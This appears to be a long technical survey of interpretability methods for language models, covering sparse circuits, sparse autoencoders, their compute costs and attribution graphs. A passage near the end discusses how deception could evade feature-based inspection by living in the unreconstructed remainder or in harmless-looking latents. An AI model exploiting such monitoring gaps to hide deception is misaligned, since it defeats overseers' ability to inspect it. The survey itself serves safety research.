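The circuit averages opening brackets over the text instead of counting them. If the text so far has n tokens and b of them are opening brackets, the signal is proportional to b/n. Adding numbers to a nested list raises n but not b, so in a long enough list the signal should fall below the threshold and the model should close the list with only one bracket. The full, unpruned model made this mistake. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when an earlier code comment contained unmatched opening brackets. These are some of the best results in the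 paper, because they show that the circuit can be used to predict how the whole model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. They may average brackets in the same way, although a different mechanism could produce the same error.

This circuit is much harder to separate from its surroundings. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The simplified account also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which add another 1,217 edges. The team merged some apparently redundant parts by hand and thought it would be difficult to trace the circuit without examples of the task.

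The team spent roughly a researcher-day interpreting each of the three circuits by hand, even after automatic pruning, and had chosen these circuits because they looked simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Does pruning find the circuit the model uses?

Pruning searches an enormous number of subsets of the model for one that performs the task, and it may find one that the full model does not rely on. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) examines this in four two-layer models trained on simple stories, three of them sparse, with 0.5 to 1.3 million non-zero weights, and one dense.

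The original result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits for matching "he" or "she" to a name and for a simplified version of the "Mary and John" task. For telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, not edges, so the advantage is not merely due to sparse models having fewer edges.

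The circuits were not always faithful to the full model. Drori tested the pruning procedure on a nonsense task, where "when leo went to the woods," should be followed by "is" and the same sentence about Rita should be followed by "when". It found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. In one pronoun circuit, a head attended evenly to every token, although it attended strongly to the name in the full model. Some nodes also changed their meaning. For example, one distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the original model.

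The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him". In the pruning data the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have been matching the first. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits got almost every same-gender prompt wrong.

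Normalisation explains part of the problem, because removing nodes shrinks the residual stream and the final normaliser then amplifies the few nodes that remain. When Drori fixed the normalisers at the full model's scales, circuits became much larger. Fixing them this way improved the circuits' behaviour on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another.

These findings don't transfer directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who set removed nodes to their average values, while Drori set them to zero. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits do not fully pass stricter tests, such as replacing the supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other text. Drori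 blames the pruning procedure and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. A small circuit with a low task loss is weak evidence of how the model works until someone tests the circuit's predictions on the full model, as Gao and colleagues did with brackets.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning. They sampled non-zero weights from MLP layers and tried to describe when each one matters. They set each weight to zero in turn, collected the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write 100 candidate Python rules for recognising such places.

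To count as successful, a rule had to account for most of the weight's effect without being too broad. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least three quarters of the rise in loss caused by removing it, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply could undo at most one quarter. The rule could cover no more than half of all positions. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights with a successful rule.

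| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

On the text used to write the rules, the dense story model looks more than half as interpretable as the sparse one, but most of that success disappears on repeated testing, so the strictest column matters most. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but not the ranking of the four models.

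Some of the rules are very specific. One weight in the Python model matters at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, and different ones matter for numbers of one, two or three digits. However, 85% of the non-zero weights in even the best model had no reliable rule. The true share may be lower, because the rules depended mostly on a token and its immediate neighbours and could not express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

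### The price of zeros

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, for both training and use. Some of the extra compute goes to multiplying by zero. If 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a computer that processes the matrix in the ordinary way does 1,000 multiplications for every one that affects the result.

Skipping the zeros is difficult because they follow no pattern, a property called unstructured sparsity. AI chips get most of their speed from special units that multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Because the non-zero weights are scattered, a program can either load whole blocks of mostly zeros into the fast units or pick out the non-zero weights one by one on the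 slower units. The team found the slower units more efficient only when fewer than 1% of weights were non-zero. A compromise format, with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, can at most double the speed.

Training also takes extra computation and memory. The procedure calculates an update for every possible weight to decide which ones should return from zero. The optimiser stores running averages for all of them, and the model starts out dense. The team thinks better software could reduce this overhead, but doesn't think better hardware could close the gap with dense training. A chip for scattered weights needs extra wiring to carry each one from memory to the right arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes space that a dense chip can use for calculation. The team therefore rules out training interpretable frontier models this way. In his post, Gao says the team accepts the downside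 of having to train a special model in return for very clean circuits.

In a model of fixed total size, allowing fewer non-zero weights makes circuits smaller and easier to interpret, but makes predictions worse. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights improves both, because the same number of connections can go in more places and each neuron has fewer of them. But a wider model has more zeros to process, which makes the hardware problem worse. Training on more text helped less, because it improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

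Widening models has not yet let the method scale far. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas even GPT-2 small has 124 million. They also say that capable models might do complex things in ways that can't be described simply. If so, more efficient training would not be enough to make them interpretable.

### Bridges to ordinary models

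Since sparse models are so inefficient, they would be useful mainly for explaining dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with *bridges*. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back.

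Training penalises errors in translating between the two models in either direction. It also includes hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and are penalised when their predictions differ from the dense model's. With L possible crossing points there are 2ᴸ ways to mix the models, so the team used only hybrid runs with a single crossing.

Two steering tests used a sparse model to change the output of a four-layer dense model. In the first, the team gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They calculated how the sparse model's quote-type channel would change if the quote were single, translated that change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second test, the team changed a channel in the sparse model that marks lines beginning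 with "if", "while" or "except". A colon follows "while True", but a new line normally follows "return True". The change raised the dense model's probability of a colon after "return True", though less steeply.

In both cases a readable part of the sparse model corresponded to a direction that affects the dense model's behaviour. But the team picked both channels by hand, and the tests don't show that the dense model computes the quote type through the same steps. Two models can share a representation at each bridge and still perform different computations between bridges. Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different seeds, but that is evidence only about their outputs.

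Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow topics such as deception or refusal, which would cost less than covering everything a frontier model does. They also want to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship model in 2020, and use them to learn which patterns to look for in larger models.

### Cheaper and larger alternatives

A dense model can be made sparse after training by deleting most of its weights. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found that this did not simplify the decisions of a vision transformer. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the model's weights, then retrained it to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognising one class of image had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes. The original model's circuits used 15.0% of all nodes, and the pruned models' circuits used 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more.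 Zhang limited the rescaling effect that Drori had found, because without that limit the pruned models' circuits looked smaller than they were.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, had more success by factorising the weights. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. The numbers passed from A to B act as new units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with such products, leaving 26.77 million non-zero weights. The loss was 3.90 at first and 3.44 after they fine-tuned those weights. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights reached 3.45, but used 2.88 billion tokens of text, over 100 times the 20.6 million used for the factorised version.

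On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar quality. On the others, removing the supposed circuit from the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance or even improved it, whereas the factorised model's circuits still worked. But this tested only a weaker form of sparse training. About a third as many weights were non-zero as in the original matrices, far more than 1 in 1,000, and the model trained from scratch lacked the limit on activations that Gao and colleagues used. Yan and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices.

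Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activations instead. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories with ordinary weights but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. A language model wrote descriptions of the neurons and used them to predict which new examples would activate each one. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. On 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept 95% of the probability that the full model gave its answer, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. These circuits come from setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's doubts about pruning apply to them too.

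Korznikov and colleagues used the same model to observe superposition as it forms, which is rarely possible. When they trained a smaller, dense MLP layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse neurons. They also estimated that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires an MLP layer about 2.3 times wider to keep the same loss. That is a modest increase, but the estimate comes from 35 very small models.

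The weights of the largest model trained to be interpretable are not especially sparse. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters and was developed by Guide Labs. Its developers built a library of over 33,000 concepts, automatically labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them, and trained the model to pass its final vector through a module that represents those concepts. The module adds the concepts' contributions to a remainder for whatever the library doesn't cover, so every logit splits exactly into these parts.

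By the company's measurements, the module has a small effect on how performance scales, and the penalty does not grow over a thousandfold range of training compute. Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark scores within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is a far better record on model size and compute than weight-sparse transformers have, but the exact split covers only the last step before the output. The transformer below the module is still dense, and a list of the concepts behind an answer does not explain how the network determined that those concepts applied.

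## Sparse autoencoders and what they cost at scale

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations recorded while a language model processes a large body of text, leaving the model itself unchanged. Researchers don't have to retrain the model or accept a weaker one, so they have applied SAEs to far larger models than weight-sparse training has reached. But SAEs need a large dictionary and many recorded activations, and the dictionary fails to reproduce part of each activation vector.

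### One vector through the dictionary

For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the latent values f, and the decoder computes the reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), and then x̂ = Df + c.

E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned vectors. Each row of E determines how strongly one latent responds to x. Each column of D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

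‖x − x̂‖² + λ × the sum of fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ over all latents,

where dᵢ is the column for latent i. This version of the loss comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Multiplying each latent by the length of its column closes a loophole, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns, without making f any sparser.

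A toy example has two dimensions and three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose E uses the same directions, b is (−4, −4, −0.5) and c is zero. The vector x = (3.1, 3.9) then goes through these steps:

1. Multiplying by E gives (3.1, 3.9, 4.98), which is how far x extends along each direction.
2. Adding b gives (−0.9, −0.1, 4.48), and the ReLU turns the negative values into zeros. Only the third latent is active, so L0 is 1.
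3. The decoder returns 4.48 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.69, 3.58).

A researcher would now describe x as "the third latent, at strength 4.48" and would leave out the remainder, (0.41, 0.32).

Most of that remainder is avoidable. Squared error is lowest when the third latent is 4.98, but the penalty moves the minimum of the loss to 4.98 − λ/2, or 4.48 with λ = 1. This effect, called shrinkage, raises the squared error in the example from 0.02 to 0.27. Two newer designs avoid it. TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Its drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, however many it needs. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the others to zero, so the number of active latents can vary. Its loss penalises L0 directly. In the example, TopK with k = 1 or JumpReLU with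 thresholds of 4.5 would return 4.98.

Large dictionaries also develop dead latents, which stop activating during training and contribute nothing. In tests by Gao and colleagues, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. The team reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to model the remaining error.

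### From one layer of Claude to every layer of Gemma

Until 2024 it was unclear whether SAEs would work on anything but small transformers. Templeton and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, which left about 12 million. Many of the latents they examined matched recognisable concepts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images as well as text, although they had trained the SAEs only on text.

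A few weeks later Gao and colleagues published their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. They trained it on activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. They used passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

Both projects covered one layer of a model that outsiders could not inspect. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) covers every layer of two open Google DeepMind models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few layers of the 27B model. Its SAEs were trained on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. The main release has over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) extends this to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion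 parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters, many times the number in the largest Gemma 3 model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters.

The company Goodfire has worked on larger open-weight models, but has covered them less fully. It began with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* then introduced two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, describes one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Goodfire also collected 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, according to *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*. That is somewhat less than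 the 4 to 16 billion tokens used for each Gemma Scope SAE, but it shows that collecting activations from a model of this size is now a manageable engineering task.

| Model | Coverage | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | One layer | Up to 34 million |
| GPT-4 | One layer | Up to 16 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | Every layer, three sites | Up to 131,000 (1 million at three layers) |
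| Gemma 3 27B | Every layer, three sites | Up to about 260,000 (1 million at four layers) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Every layer, residual stream | About 80,000 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Every layer, residual stream | Up to about 130,000 |

The projects that covered every layer used dictionaries about a hundred times smaller than those for Claude and GPT-4. Because of the cost, none of them trained dictionaries with tens of millions of latents for every layer.

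### How large a complete dictionary would be

The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training tokens. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss fell roughly as a power law with compute, and that the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They used this trend to plan their largest run.

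Gao and colleagues fitted a more detailed formula to GPT-4 dictionaries trained until they stopped improving. With n latents, of which k are active on each token, the share of variance left unexplained is approximately

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The second term does not depend on n, so it sets a floor on the unexplained share that a larger dictionary cannot lower. For k = 32, this floor is about 0.20. The first term is about 0.16 for a million latents and 0.10 for 16 million, so making the dictionary 16 times larger reduces the unexplained share only from 0.36 to 0.30. Allowing 128 active latents lowers the floor to 0.18. The team had not been sure that such a floor should exist. They suggested that activations may contain noise or other kinds of structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture. They also found that adding latents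 reduced the error less in larger models of the GPT-4 family.

Reconstruction error doesn't show which concepts are missing, so Templeton and colleagues also looked for particular ones. Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept's frequency in text largely determined whether it had its own latent. A dictionary with N live latents had about an even chance of including a concept that occurred about once in N tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

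Activation vectors in Gemma 2 27B have 4,608 entries, so each latent in a sparse autoencoder needs 4,608 encoder weights and 4,608 decoder weights. A billion latents would need 9.2 trillion weights for a single layer, about 340 times as many as the whole model has.

Training such a dictionary would be harder still, because rare concepts also require more text. If an SAE must see a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, ten times as many latents need ten times as many tokens and a hundred times the compute. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth for GPT-4, where the number of tokens needed for convergence rose roughly as n^0.65, with n the number of latents. At that rate, ten times as many latents would need about 45 times the compute. They noted that this trend must eventually break, because if it continued, each latent would have almost no data to learn from.

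Templeton and colleagues thought they had quite likely found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet's middle layer contains. They wrote that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, which they considered untenable without far more efficient algorithms. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024) similarly suggests that a full map of a frontier model may need billions or trillions of features.

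It is also unclear what "complete" would mean. Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary are finer divisions of concepts that a smaller one already has. In Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Other latents were new, including a group about earthquakes. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features and no way to tell whether they had found them all.

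### Storage and compute

Gemma Scope shows what the narrower, broader approach costs in practice. The team saved activations to disk and trained many SAEs on each set. The storage needed is

layers × sites × width × bytes per number × tokens.

*Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma team's technical report, gives the 27B model 46 layers and a width of 4,608. With three sites per layer, 4 bytes per number and 8 billion tokens, which were typical settings for Gemma Scope, the total would be

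46 × 3 × 4,608 × 4 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁶ bytes,

or about 20 petabytes. Each token, itself only a few characters of text, takes up 2.5 megabytes. The attention site is in fact slightly narrower than the others, which would reduce the total by about 4%. As a check, the same formula gives about 18 pebibytes for the 2B and 9B models together (a pebibyte is 1.13 petabytes), and Lieberum and colleagues report about 17. The 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2 are higher because that project covered five models, each in a base version and a chat version.

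The storage needed for activations grows more slowly than the model does. Gemma 2 27B has almost three times as many parameters as the 9B model but needs only 1.4 times as much space per token, because a layer's parameters grow faster than its activation vectors. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as rerunning the model once to regenerate them. The disks must also be fast, since training a single SAE for Gemma 2 9B can use more than a gibibyte of activations per second.

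Google DeepMind published two figures for Gemma Scope's compute. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, while the announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), put it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Training a language model takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses this rule and arrives at 3.14 × 10²³ operations for the largest GPT-3 model. Gemma 2 9B has 9.24 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives

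6 × 9.24 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ operations.

Fifteen percent of this is 6.7 × 10²², which is 21% of the GPT-3 figure, so the two published numbers agree. Leaving out the 9B model's embedding table would lower the 21% to 19%, a difference well within the rounding of "about 15%".

The 15% figure leaves out some of the compute used to train the 9B model, which learned partly by imitating the predictions of a larger model. If that larger model was Gemma 2 27B, as the technical report implies, generating the predictions took about as much compute as the training itself, and Gemma Scope's share of the total falls to about 8%. A large company can afford either share, but few groups outside industry can, which is why Lieberum and colleagues released their SAEs publicly.

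### Replaying a smaller set of activations

More recent work reduces the storage that SAE training needs. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested whether an SAE needs fresh activations at every training step or can reuse a smaller stored set. They fixed the total number of training activations, counting repeats, and varied how many were distinct. In the extreme case, they trained the SAE on the same small set 128 times.

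Reconstruction improved quickly as the number of distinct activations grew, then levelled off. With 1.28 billion training tokens, a dictionary of 16,000 latents needed only 20 million distinct activations, shown 64 times each, to come within half a percentage point of the best explained variance. This cut storage from 9.54 tebibytes to 152.6 gibibytes. A dictionary of 128,000 latents needed 160 million, an eightfold reduction. Across all the training budgets and dictionary sizes in the main experiment, the reductions ranged from 8 to 64 times. With a stricter tolerance of a quarter of a percentage point, the smallest reduction was fourfold. Automated scores of how well descriptions fit the latents also held up at the recommended sizes.

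If 160 million activations were also enough for an 8-billion-token run, the 20 petabytes estimated above would fall to about 0.4. Nobody has tested this. The largest dictionary needed more activations at the largest budget than at the second largest, so the reduction could be smaller.

The savings also shrink as dictionaries grow. At the largest budget, every dictionary needed about 1,200 distinct activations per latent. The frequency rule from Sonnet may explain why. If a dictionary with N latents can include concepts that occur about once in N tokens, then a set of 1,200 × N activations contains about 1,200 examples of the rarest concepts it can learn. Replaying the set cannot add concepts that are missing from it. At the same ratio, 16 million latents would need about 20 billion distinct activations, half of what Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. A billion latents would need 1.2 trillion,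 or about 11 petabytes for one layer of Gemma 2 27B at 2 bytes per number. These figures extrapolate far beyond the tested range, but they suggest that replay mainly helps when training small dictionaries.

Replay reduces the compute needed to run the language model, but the SAE still trains on the full number of tokens. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running time. Their main experiment used single training runs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, though smaller tests on other layers, three Qwen models, mathematical text and Python code showed the same levelling off. Replay also does not reduce the unexplained variance. Their best dictionary in the main experiment explained 72% of the variance, and their fitted formula has a ceiling of 76% at 32 active latents per token. The GPT-4 formula implies a similar ceiling of 80% at the same sparsity, although the teams studied different models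 and used somewhat different SAEs.

### The reconstruction gap

The part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct affects the model's performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at a single layer with reconstructions from their largest SAE, the model performed only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This drop in performance is the reconstruction gap. Tracing a whole computation requires SAEs at many layers, where the errors can accumulate.

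Where the SAE sits affects how much damage its errors do. In Gemma 2, SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs, and the residual stream left a roughly similar share of variance unexplained, but those on the residual stream raised the loss more. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because a single attention or MLP block usually contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error in the stream. An error in the stream itself affects everything later layers read.

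The gap also varies with the text. The Gemma Scope SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because their training text was mostly English. An average loss on familiar text can therefore understate the error on the text a safety researcher cares about. The switch to chat mattered less, since SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B raised the loss on the chat version's own responses only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version did.

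Explaining the latents loses more information. Gao and colleagues tried to run GPT-2 small using only the explained part of a dictionary. They described each latent with short token patterns that included wildcards, used these to predict its values, and passed the predictions through the decoder. The result explained more of GPT-2 small than a list of common token pairs would, which is a modest achievement, but the patterns were too simple to express many ideas.

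Richer explanations are hard to check at this scale. One latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" scored well on an earlier automated test. The test mostly rewarded explanations for matching cases where the latent was active and barely penalised them for also matching cases where it was inactive. Gao and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. They also reported that many activations of GPT-4's latents did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

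Several improvements have followed since 2024. TopK and JumpReLU remove shrinkage, which Templeton and colleagues believed significantly harmed their Sonnet dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues trained a few of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries further on a combined loss:

(reconstruction error + αβ × KL) / (1 + β).

KL measures how far the model's predictions shift when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The factor α puts the two errors on the same scale, and β sets how much the shift in predictions counts. The KL term trains the SAE to preserve what affects the output, even where that accounts for little of the variance. The team also penalised latents that were active too often, and eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens. Allowing more active latents can also improve reconstruction. In experiments by Koriagin and colleagues, a JumpReLU dictionary with about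 100 active latents per token explained 76% of the variance, compared with 68% for dictionaries of the same size with 32 active latents.

It is hard to say how much of the GPT-4 gap these changes would close, because McDougall and colleagues study smaller models and mainly report the rise in loss and the unexplained variance rather than compute recovered. The 2024 and 2025 Gemma Scope papers both list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice. By 2025 the Gemma Scope team was less enthusiastic about basic research into new SAE designs and more interested in tracing circuits and in practical uses.

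### What the remainder means for claims about a model

How much the remainder matters depends on the kind of claim. An activation is exactly the sum of its reconstruction and its remainder, so a researcher can change one latent, leave the remainder as it was, and see what the original model does. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Sonnet that was active in dialogue, especially where an assistant was speaking. When they set it to a strongly negative value and asked Sonnet who it was, Sonnet described itself as a person. This is evidence that the latent's direction affects the model's behaviour, even though the dictionary is incomplete.

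Latents can also reveal intermediate steps in a model's computation. In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and the model must complete "John feels". The two latents that contributed most to "sad" over "happy" represented a wish to be alone and sadness. Setting each active latent to zero in turn showed its effect on the model's output. But tests of this kind find only steps that the dictionary includes, so they would miss any computation that runs through the part of the activations the dictionary doesn't capture.

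Claims that something is absent are much weaker. Sonnet had information about London boroughs for which the researchers found no latent. A model can also represent a specific idea by combining general latents, such as representing New York City with latents for large cities, non-capitals and New York State. So even if no latent for deception is active, the model may still be representing deception in the part of its activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, or through several latents that each look harmless. This is a serious obstacle to using a complete list of features to rule out dangerous circuits.

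Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying, power-seeking and bias, but warned that knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, and from lying in practice. Finding a latent for deception is therefore not enough to show that a model deceives. Other researchers have questioned whether latents reveal anything at all, by comparing dictionaries trained with different seeds, and by comparing dictionaries with those from untrained networks and with simpler probes.

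The 10% figure compares average losses, so it does not show which abilities GPT-4 loses with the SAE in place, or whether its remaining abilities match those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. If the added loss is mainly on rare and difficult text, where larger models tend to have their advantage, the SAE would be least informative about the capabilities that distinguish a frontier model from its predecessors. Testing this would require measuring the SAE's effect on each capability separately.

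## Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAEs describe what a model represents at one point, but explaining an answer also requires knowing how the model gets from one point to the next. If a researcher has one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, the layer's nonlinear neurons still lie between them, so the effect of an earlier latent on a later one depends on the rest of the input. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the layer.

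### Replacing an MLP layer

For an MLP layer with input x and output y, a transcoder computes

z = JumpReLU(Ex + b), and then ŷ = Dz + c.

The equations are almost the same as an SAE's, but training compares ŷ with the layer's output y instead of its input x. Each latent has a fixed row of E, which determines what it responds to, and a fixed column of D, which it adds to the residual stream. Two latents in different layers therefore have a fixed direct connection. Suppose the earlier one has the value 2, and its column of D has a dot product of 0.7 with the later one's row of E. Normalisation aside, the earlier latent adds 1.4 to the later one's input, whatever other latents are active.

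When each layer has its own transcoder, the transcoders often learn separate latents for the same concept. This happens because the residual stream in many models grows exponentially from layer to layer, so later layers have to keep amplifying older information or newer information will drown it out. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

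Their solution was the *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Each latent still reads the stream at one layer, but it has a separate output column for that layer's MLP and for every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = D(1→ℓ) z₁ + D(2→ℓ) z₂ + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) z_ℓ,

where D(k→ℓ) holds the columns that layer k's latents use to write to layer ℓ. The CLT reduced the Copenhagen path to latents in the first layer. Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to break because one latent is missing from the dictionary. However, the merging can also hide real steps. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers, and the CLT graph omits this. If the original model works that way, the CLT misrepresents it.

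### From a prompt to a graph

An *attribution graph* shows which latents influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could reach this answer in two steps, by way of Texas, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers proceeded as follows:

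1. Build a replacement model by substituting the CLT's reconstruction for the output of every MLP layer. The attention layers stay as they are.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step, and treat these numbers as constants.
3. Add an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the MLP's true output minus the reconstruction. The result is the *local replacement model*.
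4. Compute the linear effect of each active latent, input token and error term on every later latent and on the output.
5. Prune the parts with little influence on the answer.
6. Label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.
7. Change these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the third step, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as Haiku. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which describes the same procedure, explains that these terms are specific to one input, so the match holds only for that input.

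Freezing attention and normalisation leaves each latent's own threshold as the only nonlinearity. The effect of a source latent on a target is then

(value of the source) × (weight from source to target).

The weight of an edge between two latents in an attribution graph is the effect of one on the other, summed over all paths through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads that don't pass through a third latent. The incoming effects on a latent add up to its value before the threshold. One backward pass gives all the effects on a single target, so the compute needed for a graph grows with the number of active latents.

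Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To prune them, the team took their absolute values, scaled each node's inputs to add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The sum

B = A + A² + A³ + …

then gives the combined strength of paths of every length. For example, if the output receives half its input from one latent, which receives 40% of its own input from another, that path gives the second latent an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. By default the team kept the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 connections. On one prompt about an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, while keeping 95% of the influence would have left 236.

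Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group related nodes together. In the Dallas graph, several latents relate to Texas, including one for Texan law and government. Their differences don't matter for this prompt, so the researchers treated them as one unit. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

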